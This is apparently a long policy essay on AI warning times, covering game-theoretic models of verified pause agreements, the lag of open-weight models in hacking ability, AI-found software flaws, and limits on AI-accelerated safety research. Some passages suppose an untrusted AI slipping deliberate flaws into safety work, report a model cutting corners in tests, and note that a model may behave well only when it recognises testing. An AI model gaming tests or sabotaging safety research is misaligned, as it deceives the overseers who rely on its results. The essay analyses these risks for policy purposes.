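Supporters of MAIM also reply that it describes the situation states are already in and could provide a basis for cooperation and verification. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is sceptical of the comparison with nuclear deterrence. But if the supporters are right that states would attack anyway, inspections become more valuable, because a state that could check on its rival would have less reason to attack on a guess.

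### How long an agreement can last

Gan models an agreement between two countries to calculate how much time inspectors would have and whether the countries would pay for enough inspection. In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. Both agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while they continue safety research, but either could secretly keep improving its AI.

If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. At first, about 81% of its progress comes from copying the leader. As the gap closes, it has less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research. (On this reasoning, an American pause could last longer than the six months that Scher and colleagues estimate.)

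The leader can't use all 12 months, because it needs time to restart its own programme:

usable window = catch-up time − restart delay

A cheater gains if nobody catches it in time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both cooperate, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors catch the cheater within the window, the other side restarts and both countries race. A country therefore expects to gain nothing by cheating once its chance of being caught reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

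To get that chance, inspectors need a high enough monitoring rate, which is the average number of times a month that they would discover a breakout in progress:

monitoring rate needed = temptation to cheat ÷ usable window

The temptation is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the gain from successful cheating (3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2) over the gain from cooperating (2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5), which comes to 0.383. With a 12-month window, the countries need a monitoring rate of 0.383 ÷ 12 = 0.032 a month. But neither will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating. Gan sets the cost at 27 for each unit of the monitoring rate, so the highest rate they will accept is 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 a month. At that rate, the window must last at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056 = 6.89 months.

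The window shrinks even if both countries obey the agreement, because they keep installing chips. If computing power grows as fast as in Gan's takeoff scenario, a follower that decided to cheat after one year could do its own research twice as fast as at the start, and after two years four times as fast. Its catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two, even if the gap between the two countries' AI hadn't changed. Catch-up time wouldn't halve each year because the follower would copy no faster than before.

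| Months into the pause | Usable window with no restart delay (months) | Monitoring rate needed (per month) | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so cooperation is still barely worthwhile at month 18 but not at month 24. The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that at least one country would do better by refusing to pay. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years.

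A fixed detection deadline, like those used in nuclear inspections, would therefore fail. If inspectors took ten months to discover a breakout, they would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

If monitoring costs half as much, the countries need a window of only 3.45 months, and cooperation remains worthwhile through month 31.8. The agreement doesn't collapse then, because so little of the pause is left that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the beginning.

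If the leader takes one month to restart, the last workable date moves up from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it takes two months, to month 10.9. A leader that kept its staff, chips and plans ready could therefore stay in the agreement about four months longer for each month of delay it avoided, but that readiness would also make it easier for the leader to cheat.

The countries could also agree to do equally good safety research and let inspectors check it. This would make cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's example, it extends the agreement to month 25.5.

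Countries have less time to catch a violation when they are more evenly matched. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring. Plan A would shorten the time available because it would bring China much closer to the United States in computing power and research methods.

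### What the model leaves unproved

The payoffs are illustrative. They depend partly on how much a country cares about survival and how much it cares about controlling the future, and Gan says no evidence guides either value. How long the agreement would last depends heavily on such choices. If the leader would end up with 55% of the control after a race instead of 50%, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8.

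The model's standard for success is also low. A 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Leaders may cheat because they misjudge the odds or hold different values from the ones Gan assumes. Even with a full 12-month window, the highest monitoring rate the countries would accept catches a breakout only 49% of the time, or 74% if monitoring cost half as much.

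Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and everyone believes their findings. In practice, a finding might rest on a suspicious electricity bill or a defector's story, and governments would spend part of the available time arguing about it.

Gan also assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. In his simulation, however, a leader that waits the full 36 months before restarting still reaches the end of takeoff first. A temporary lead would be decisive only if the follower could exploit it before the leader caught up, for example by disabling the leader's data centres. This may explain part of the difference between Gan's figure of months and Plan A's decade, which is how long a hidden project would need to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

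The most awkward assumption is that the leader would restart at all. In the simulation, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. Keeping to the full pause reduces that to 2.3%, if the first country to finish takeoff can protect everyone from the other's AI. When Gan puts risks of that size into the game, a leader that catches its rival cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than race. The follower knows this, so monitoring doesn't deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk from racing has fallen enough to make the leader's threat to restart believable, but cooperation is then worthwhile only until month 10.4.

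### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but not yet an agreement of this kind. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. In its account of the meeting, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

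Other claims come only from American officials. Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this. None of the written or spoken points concerns inspections or limits on training.

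An incident channel could shorten the detection lag for accidents. If a Chinese company lost control of a model, officials in Beijing could warn Washington within hours, whereas American intelligence might take weeks to find out. The channel would do little to reveal a breakout, since a country that was cheating wouldn't report itself. A government with ambiguous evidence of cheating might still use it to ask for an explanation before restarting its own programme or attacking. But a guilty rival would have reason to drag out the conversation, because each day of talking would leave the other government less time to respond.

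IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres under Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. If serious work began in December 2026, the countries could start using it between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers slow down.

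## How much time do safety research and public defences need?

Inspectors, regulators and monitoring teams use warning time to stop something. Under two other plans, people use it to build protection. In the first, they repair vulnerable software and prepare for epidemics before criminals gain a dangerous ability. In the second, researchers solve the technical problems of AI safety during takeoff, with AI doing much of the work.

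### The adaptation buffer

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later. A government can keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but it can't stop a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, from spreading for long. Trying to do so would mean watching more and more people with less and less success.

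Toner was answering Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose strategy includes keeping dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. She proposed using the adaptation buffer instead. While only a few companies have models with a given ability, everyone else knows roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and better forecasts lengthen it by letting defenders start before any model has the ability. Toner thought the buffer for biology had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.

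*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what defenders could do in that time. It divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and the harm causes wider damage. Most AI safety measures act on the first two steps. Adaptation assumes the ability already exists and has spread, and acts on the last three.

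| Kind of adaptation | What it does | Examples for attacks on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes dangerous use harder or more costly | International justice agreements, better detection of intrusions |
| Defence | Makes the attack less likely to succeed | AI-assisted cyberdefence, networks for sharing information |
| Remedy | Limits the damage afterwards | Backup systems, rapid repair plans, compensation |

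A short buffer limits remedies the least, because a government can set up a compensation scheme after an attack, although it would have to install backup generators beforehand. Bernardi and colleagues don't estimate how long any of these measures would take.

### How long the buffer lasts

The buffer ends when an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, gains the ability. The developer can't monitor how the model is used or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards.

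In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with the best closed ones on hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks, such as breaking into a corporate network in 32 steps, it matched a model from nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

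Others get similar results. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of the same February model as AISI did. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the lag depends on whether developers can see the test questions.

| Measured by | Ability | Lag (months) |
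|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | Hacking | 4 |
| CAISI | Overall | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Overall | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The longer lag on private benchmarks may be closer to the truth, since developers can tune their models to public ones. Relying on a single test can also mislead defenders into thinking the buffer is gone. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained specifically to find security flaws, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a public test of that skill, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

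But AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't try to get the best performance out of them. It also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the sudden jump that the best closed models made in April 2026.

### What defenders did with a head start

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was one of the models behind that jump. Anthropic shared it with about 50 organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws after a month. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

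Well-staffed companies could also fix software flaws quickly. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that one Firefox release fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview. An earlier release had fixed 22 found by an older model.

Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, were much slower. Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of reported flaws, published in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November.

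| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open, even if no more arrived. The backlog also includes many older reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 60% of the flaws reported by then had no known patch more than five months later.

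The true position is somewhat better, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. It also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are probably false alarms, and many others describe minor flaws. Still, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably excludes flaws that are still unpatched.

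In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about how few flaws had patches in May. He objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Exploiting flaws is a separate skill, and Epoch AI judged Mythos a major advance in it after combining about fifteen benchmarks.

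OpenAI's equivalent programme is Daybreak. It gives approved defenders access to OpenAI's general models with fewer restrictions, and gives a smaller group access to models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the aim as getting these models to defenders before attackers use AI on a large scale. OpenAI has also offered $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and infrastructure operators.

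OpenAI's Daybreak includes a project that writes and tests patches as well as finding flaws. *Daybreak* reports 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects, with 661 patches produced and 458 accepted by maintainers. The accepted patches amount to 24% of the issues, twice Anthropic's share. The two companies count differently and work with different projects, so the shares aren't directly comparable, but a maintainer can probably review a finished patch faster than write one.

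Companies that repair their own code have done better than either. By June, about three months after OpenAI launched its security tool, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of the tool's findings as fixed.

### How a patch helps attackers

When a developer publishes a patch, an attacker can study it to work out the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. This used to take rare expertise. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to the AI model Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from eight of them without help. The model did the same with eight of 21 patches to the core of Windows, where it couldn't see the source code.

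Open-weight models can now do some of this. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

Defenders therefore have to install patches quickly as well as write them. Narayanan and Kapoor count slow adoption as a protection in *AI as Normal Technology*, but slow adoption of patches hurts defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic of open releases who says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. But the article also says that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

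### Does the work fit in the buffer?

The software industry usually discloses a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner, to give users time to update. Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost eleven months later.

| Defensive task | Time needed (months) | Margin with a 4-month buffer | Margin with a 7-month buffer |
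|---|---|---|---|
| Patch one serious flaw and allow 45 days for updates | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Use the full 90-day disclosure period | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Develop a vaccine as quickly as for COVID-19 | 11 | −7 | −4 |
| Clear Anthropic's open reports at the recent pace | 45 | −41 | −38 |

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it gave security partners early access. Anthropic reports that patching one serious flaw takes about that long on average, which leaves no time for users to install the patch. The delay is long enough to fix any particular flaw but far too short to fix them all, so defenders do best to start with the flaws that would do the most damage.

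The vaccine figure is even less reassuring than it looks, because nobody can start developing a vaccine against an engineered virus until they know which virus it is. During the buffer, defenders can only prepare measures that work against many viruses. Toner suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. None of the sources in the table above measured the open-weight lag for biology, and AISI warns against inferring it from the lag for hacking.

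### A model that is dangerous before its release

Toner says that her argument is about people misusing AI and doesn't cover AI takeover. People have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, but no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

OpenAI identifies two ways its Astra model could do severe harm in cyberspace. Criminals could use it, or it could act on its own. The second could happen during internal development, before the buffer starts. No open-weight lag, however long, would have given Hugging Face any warning of OpenAI's unreleased model.

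Hardened software would still hinder an escaped model, but defenders using an older model may miss flaws that the next one can find. OpenAI had already found two flaws in Chrome's V8 software with a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, when it announced the two that Astra had found during its V8 test.

A head start also gives more people access to less restricted models. GPT-5.6-Cyber carries out 95% of requests in OpenAI's test of advanced hacking help, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol carries out 1.5%. OpenAI checks users' identities and monitors their work, and since September it has required hardware security keys for individual accounts. But each new partner is another place where a criminal could steal access.

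Adaptation can't replace the safeguards that companies' thresholds are supposed to trigger. If a model is dangerous inside the company, protection has to come from the company or from safety research that the company can use in time.

### Safety research during takeoff

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers could compress decades of intellectual progress into years or months. If this applies to safety research, even a short takeoff may leave plenty of time for it. Six months of research at ten times the usual speed would produce five years' worth of progress. Researchers would also be studying the dangerous systems themselves instead of extrapolating from weaker ones.

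But as in capability research, running experiments and checking the results take calendar time, however fast the researchers think. The table shows how much ordinary research would fit into six months if AI sped up everything except those two steps.

| Share of the work that AI can't speed up | If AI does the rest 10 times as fast | If AI does the rest 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 50 years |
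| 10% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 30% | 1.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 50% | 11 months | 12 months |

If a third or more of the work can't go faster, the AI's capability hardly matters. Nobody knows which row of the table fits safety research, and it probably varies by problem. A mathematical proof might be near the top, while a study of whether a model stays honest over months of real work would be near the bottom.

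Project Glasswing has already shown something similar in computer security. AI made finding flaws much faster, and people became the bottleneck. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 (17%).

Those candidate flaws were relatively easy to check because reviewers could try to reproduce them. Reviewers confirmed 94% of those they examined. A claim that a new training method makes models honest is much harder to check, because a dishonest model might pass the same tests as an honest one.

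The problem is worse if the AI doing the research isn't trustworthy. Suppose the AI produces 1,000 safety results, of which 20 contain a serious mistake or a deliberate flaw. If people check a random 17% and spot every problem in those, they would find three or four of the 20 and miss at least 16. They could have other AI systems check the rest, but similar models may share its blind spots or aims.

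GPT-5.6 Sol cut corners in OpenAI's hacking tests. A model that did the same in safety research might produce something that satisfied the graders without solving the problem. Astra has behaved better. In one set of tests, when an automatic reviewer blocked one of its actions, Astra never tried to get around the block. This is encouraging, although a model might also behave well because it recognised that it was being tested.

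AI also speeds up the work that makes models more dangerous. Completing five years' worth of safety research in six months helps little if capabilities advance by ten years' worth in the same period. A developer can change the balance by slowing down or by moving computing power from capability research to safety.

### When slowing down lowers the risk

Gan's paper on risk ceilings models that choice using two sources of danger. *State hazard* comes from operating a model of a given capability, and it builds up with every month of use. *Step hazard* comes from training a more capable model, whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues.

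A pause therefore lowers total risk only if safety researchers learn enough during it:

value of a month's pause = (reduction in later hazard from a month's research × hazard still ahead) − hazard of waiting

Gan's 75% chance of catastrophe over an 18-month takeoff corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, where a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^−H. He assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes about 8.3% of all later hazard. The first row below uses his figures for the start of takeoff, and the other rows follow from his equations.

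| When the pause begins | Later hazard removed by a month's research | Hazard of waiting a month | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of takeoff | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 15.1 (halfway through the capability range) | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.036 |
| Month 17.0 (three quarters of the way) | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

Early in takeoff, waiting adds almost no risk because the model in use isn't very dangerous, and nearly all the danger lies ahead. Late in takeoff, the model in use is already dangerous and there is less left to protect. In Gan's scenario, a month's pause stops being worthwhile at month 15.9.

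If the developer also moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety research, safety knowledge grows about twice as fast, and a pause reduces the chance of catastrophe if it starts before month 16.7. A year-long pause at the start cuts that chance from 75% to 15%. By the same equations, starting the pause at month 17 would raise the chance to about 81%. A developer that waits for unmistakable signs of danger before pausing could easily wait too long.

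This result depends on the developer keeping its latest model in use during the pause. Gan doesn't model the option of switching to an older model, which could avoid much of the hazard of waiting. That would be a good reason to keep an older model ready.

Slowing AI development can make catastrophe more likely if safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of the developer's computing power, which delays the end of takeoff by a year. If safety research is useless, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because models spend longer at each dangerous level. Under the same assumption, making researchers use AI models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points.

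An early pause is a partial exception, because computing power keeps growing during it and the developer later passes through the dangerous levels faster. A year's pause at the start therefore lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything during it. This assumes that moving twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month, which is far from certain.

### The number nobody has measured

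Regulators might want to promise a limit on the risk in any month and a limit on delay, so that the delay doesn't let a rival take the lead. Gan tests a ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and a maximum delay of 12 months.

Without any safety research during takeoff, the final model would have a state hazard about 57 times the combined ceiling. Safety researchers would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months if they used all the computing power, so the whole reduction would take a little over 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, 18 from takeoff and 12 from the delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

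Gan proposes doing safety research first. The developer puts all its computing power into safety for up to a year while capabilities stand still. It then follows its original development path, a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out, compared with Gan's assumption | Can it keep both promises? | Loss to customers over five years | Chance of catastrophe |
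|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | — | — |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | — | — |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% of the value of AI services | 8% at most |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% | 8% at most |

This would be harder for a company than the 13% suggests, because its customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, and a rival with no such rule would be willing to serve them.

Gan warns that nobody has measured how much risk safety research removes. His own figure of 8.3% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a regime of safety checks would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. He treated that regime as a 12-month pause and worked backwards. Because the figure is derived from a forecast, it can't serve as evidence that a pause would work.

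The argument for AI labour is that this number is about to rise. If safety research became ten times as productive, the 17 months would shrink to less than two. If half of the research were worthless, the time needed would grow to 34 months, which is more than the regulator has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that current models have already made safety research far more productive. Gan replies that this is grounds for optimism but doesn't give a regulator a number to rely on.

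### Problems that can't wait for better AI

In Gan's scenario, delaying a pause until AI is better at safety research rarely helps much. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, the best time to start a year-long pause is still the beginning, as long as early findings remain useful for later models. If half of what researchers learn also becomes obsolete along the way, the best start moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%.

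MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish more broadly between problems that people can leave to a trustworthy superintelligence and problems that they can't. Some of the latter arise before one exists. Others might be solvable later in principle, but the opportunity to act on them ends early.

A small group using AI to seize power is an example of the first kind, because a superintelligence built afterwards might take orders from that group. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a race to grab the resources of space among the challenges that AI could bring on quickly. A country or company that won the race might decide how to share out those resources before anyone had asked for advice.

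Public defences include some work that can wait for better AI and some that has to start earlier. Designing a vaccine can probably wait, and can't begin until the virus appears. Factories and stockpiles take time to build regardless of who designs the vaccine. Replacing a hospital's old computers also takes time, and a hospital that starts only when an open-weight model can break into them has already used up the time it had to prepare.

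## Can a plan work when its warning time is unknown?

A developer can run a drill to measure its response time, but nobody can measure the warning time in advance. Forecasters disagree about it so widely that any single figure is a guess. A planner can instead list several possible warning times, give each a probability, and add up the probabilities of those long enough to carry out the plan.

Suppose the warning is equally likely to last one week, six months or five years. A plan that takes 12 months works only in the five-year case, so its chance of success is one in three. Cutting the response time to three months makes the plan work in the six-month case too, which raises the chance to two in three. Cutting it further to two weeks doesn't help, because that is still longer than the one-week warning.

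The average of the three warning times is about 22 months. A planner who used the average would think the 12-month plan had ten months to spare, although it fails two times in three.

The last column of the table spreads the probability over the whole range from one week to five years, because real warning times wouldn't fall on three exact values. Each doubling is equally likely, so a warning of one to two weeks is as likely as one of one to two years.

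| Response time | Chance of being in time (three equally likely warnings) | Chance of being in time (spread over the range) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 33% | 29% |
| 3 months | 67% | 54% |
| 2 weeks | 67% | 88% |
| 1 day | 100% | 100% |

With the spread-out probabilities, each halving of the response time adds about 12 percentage points to the chance that the plan works. Cutting the response time from three months to two weeks could be worthless or very valuable, depending on how likely the warning is to last between two weeks and three months.

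### Plans that fail together

Companies and governments rarely rely on one plan. They hope that if one safeguard fails, another will work. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example of how much this depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

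A short warning makes all the plans that need more time fail together. In the example above, three plans that each need three months all fail in the third of cases where the warning lasts a week. If their failures were independent, all three would fail in only one case in 27. If a company's new safeguards, a government's emergency order and a treaty partner's inspection each need three months, together they protect much less than they seem to, even though different people run them.

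Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and found that extreme or sudden advances in AI could defeat most of them. One technique uses a weaker AI to help train a stronger one. If capabilities jump, the old model may be too weak to give the new one useful feedback. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, but they argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the rest.

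The lesson applies to speed too. Suppose three plans each need three months and, given that time, each independently has an 80% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 66%, because none of them works in the one-week case. Replacing one of them with a plan that takes a day but has only a 50% chance of working raises the overall chance to 82%.

Using AI for several layers of protection creates another shared weakness, because the AIs can fail in the same ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, cites an experiment in which five coding agents, running 23 different models, produced 48 versions of the same program. The versions still had substantial failures in common. According to the paper, models' errors also become more alike as the models become more capable. This would make the checks less reliable when a developer has one AI do the work,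 a second review it and a third test it.

### Earlier signals

A planner who can't shorten the response can try to start it sooner. In the three-case example, a sign that appeared three months earlier would let a three-month plan work even in the one-week case, but one that appeared only two months earlier would not help. Anthropic was trying to start sooner when it declared its research threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

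Earlier evidence is weaker, so more of the alarms are false. Earthquake engineers have worked out the consequences for warning systems that estimate how strongly the ground will shake at a given place and send an alert seconds ahead. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) simulated an ideal system that knew an earthquake's size and location instantly. It still made many mistakes, because the shaking from a given earthquake varies by about a factor of two.

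In one example, an earthquake warning system serves a user for whom preventable damage costs 100 times as much as protective action. If the user acts only when damage is at least 50% likely, the system reduces losses by only 28%, because it misses most damaging earthquakes. If the user acts when damage is at least 5% likely, the system reduces losses by 80%, even though 79% of the alerts are false.

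Someone who only has to crouch under a desk loses a few seconds to a false alert. But an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, and Minson and colleagues doubt that early warning is a good tool for reactors.

Their calculation assumes that users keep responding after many false alerts. Tornado warnings give some reason to doubt this. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, economist Dan Sutter and a colleague report strong statistical evidence that tornadoes kill and injure more people where recent false alarms were more common. In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80% of warnings were false around the time of the deadly 2011 season, about the same share as in the earthquake example. Forecasters now miss more storms and give shorter notice, but this may still save lives if people take the remaining warnings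 more seriously.

### Faster responses

A machine keeps responding to alarms even after many false ones, and it can act when there is no time for a person to decide. Stock exchanges have used automatic trading pauses for decades.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes. Duffy (2010), chairman of CME Group, which runs the Chicago futures exchange, told the Senate that one important contract fell sharply in about half a second. Software then paused trading in it for five seconds. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to place and change orders. The company has an interest in praising its own system, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports a similar finding from the regulators, that selling pressure eased and prices began to recover. But the pause covered only that contract, and individual shares ran into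 a second shortage of buyers at about the same time.

American exchanges also have a circuit breaker that halts all stock trading for 15 minutes. Falling prices triggered it four times in March 2020. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the worst-hit shares and helped stabilise the market overall.

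China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. According to *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, a 5% move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 7 January 2016 the market closed half an hour after it opened. Analysts told Fortune (2016) that the triggers were too low and too close together. After the first halt, anyone who feared that the market would close had a reason to sell quickly, and that selling could cause the closure. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. The regulator denied that it was the main cause of the slump but accepted that it had done more harm than good.

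An automatic limit on AI could cause a similar rush. If a law paused all training when any company's model reached a published score, a company that saw a rival getting close might hurry to finish its own run before the pause. A limit that applied to each company separately would give companies less reason to hurry.

Nuclear forces have had to handle false alarms with much more at stake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes how a phone call from an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, on 9 November 1979 with news that the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. The president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. One minute before Brzezinski planned to phone the president, he was told in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

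The false warning came from software that simulated a Soviet attack. Staff at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, used it to test their computers, and its output somehow reached the live displays. A realistic rehearsal can therefore cause an emergency as well as prepare people for one. The president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard, and ten fighters had taken off by the time officials knew the warning was false.

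In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip caused two more false alarms. Bomber crews started their engines, but this time NORAD launched no fighters and the command plane stayed on the ground. The defense secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that more false alerts were possible but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or relations had been more tense.

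The Soviet Union relied on human judgement too. In September 1983 its new satellite system reported a small American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. The Arms Control Association says he defied standard procedure to do so. Chatham House attributes his decision to gut feeling and his experience that the warning systems of the time were unreliable.

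The quick responses to these alarms were reversible, which kept the alarms from becoming disasters. Fighters can land and crews can switch off their engines, but nobody can recall a launched missile. Software could likewise pause an AI training run on weak evidence, because the developer can resume it the next day. An attack on a rival's data centre should wait for a person's approval and a second, independent source of evidence.

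Even a quick pause requires someone with the authority to order it. Governments can grant that authority in advance through standing powers to pause AI research, but officials may misuse them. The Soviet Perimeter system is an extreme case of authority granted in advance. If the leadership stopped responding and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could start a semi-automatic nuclear strike. This reduced the need for a quick decision from Moscow, but it left the decision to those few officers, with much of the process automated.

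### Measures that need no warning

Some measures are already in force when the danger appears. A developer can check an AI agent's actions before they take effect, and a government can require approval before large training runs, limit how fast companies may advance, or ban the most dangerous systems. In the three-case example, such a measure isn't late even with one week of warning. It can still fail for other reasons, such as a company hiding what it is doing.

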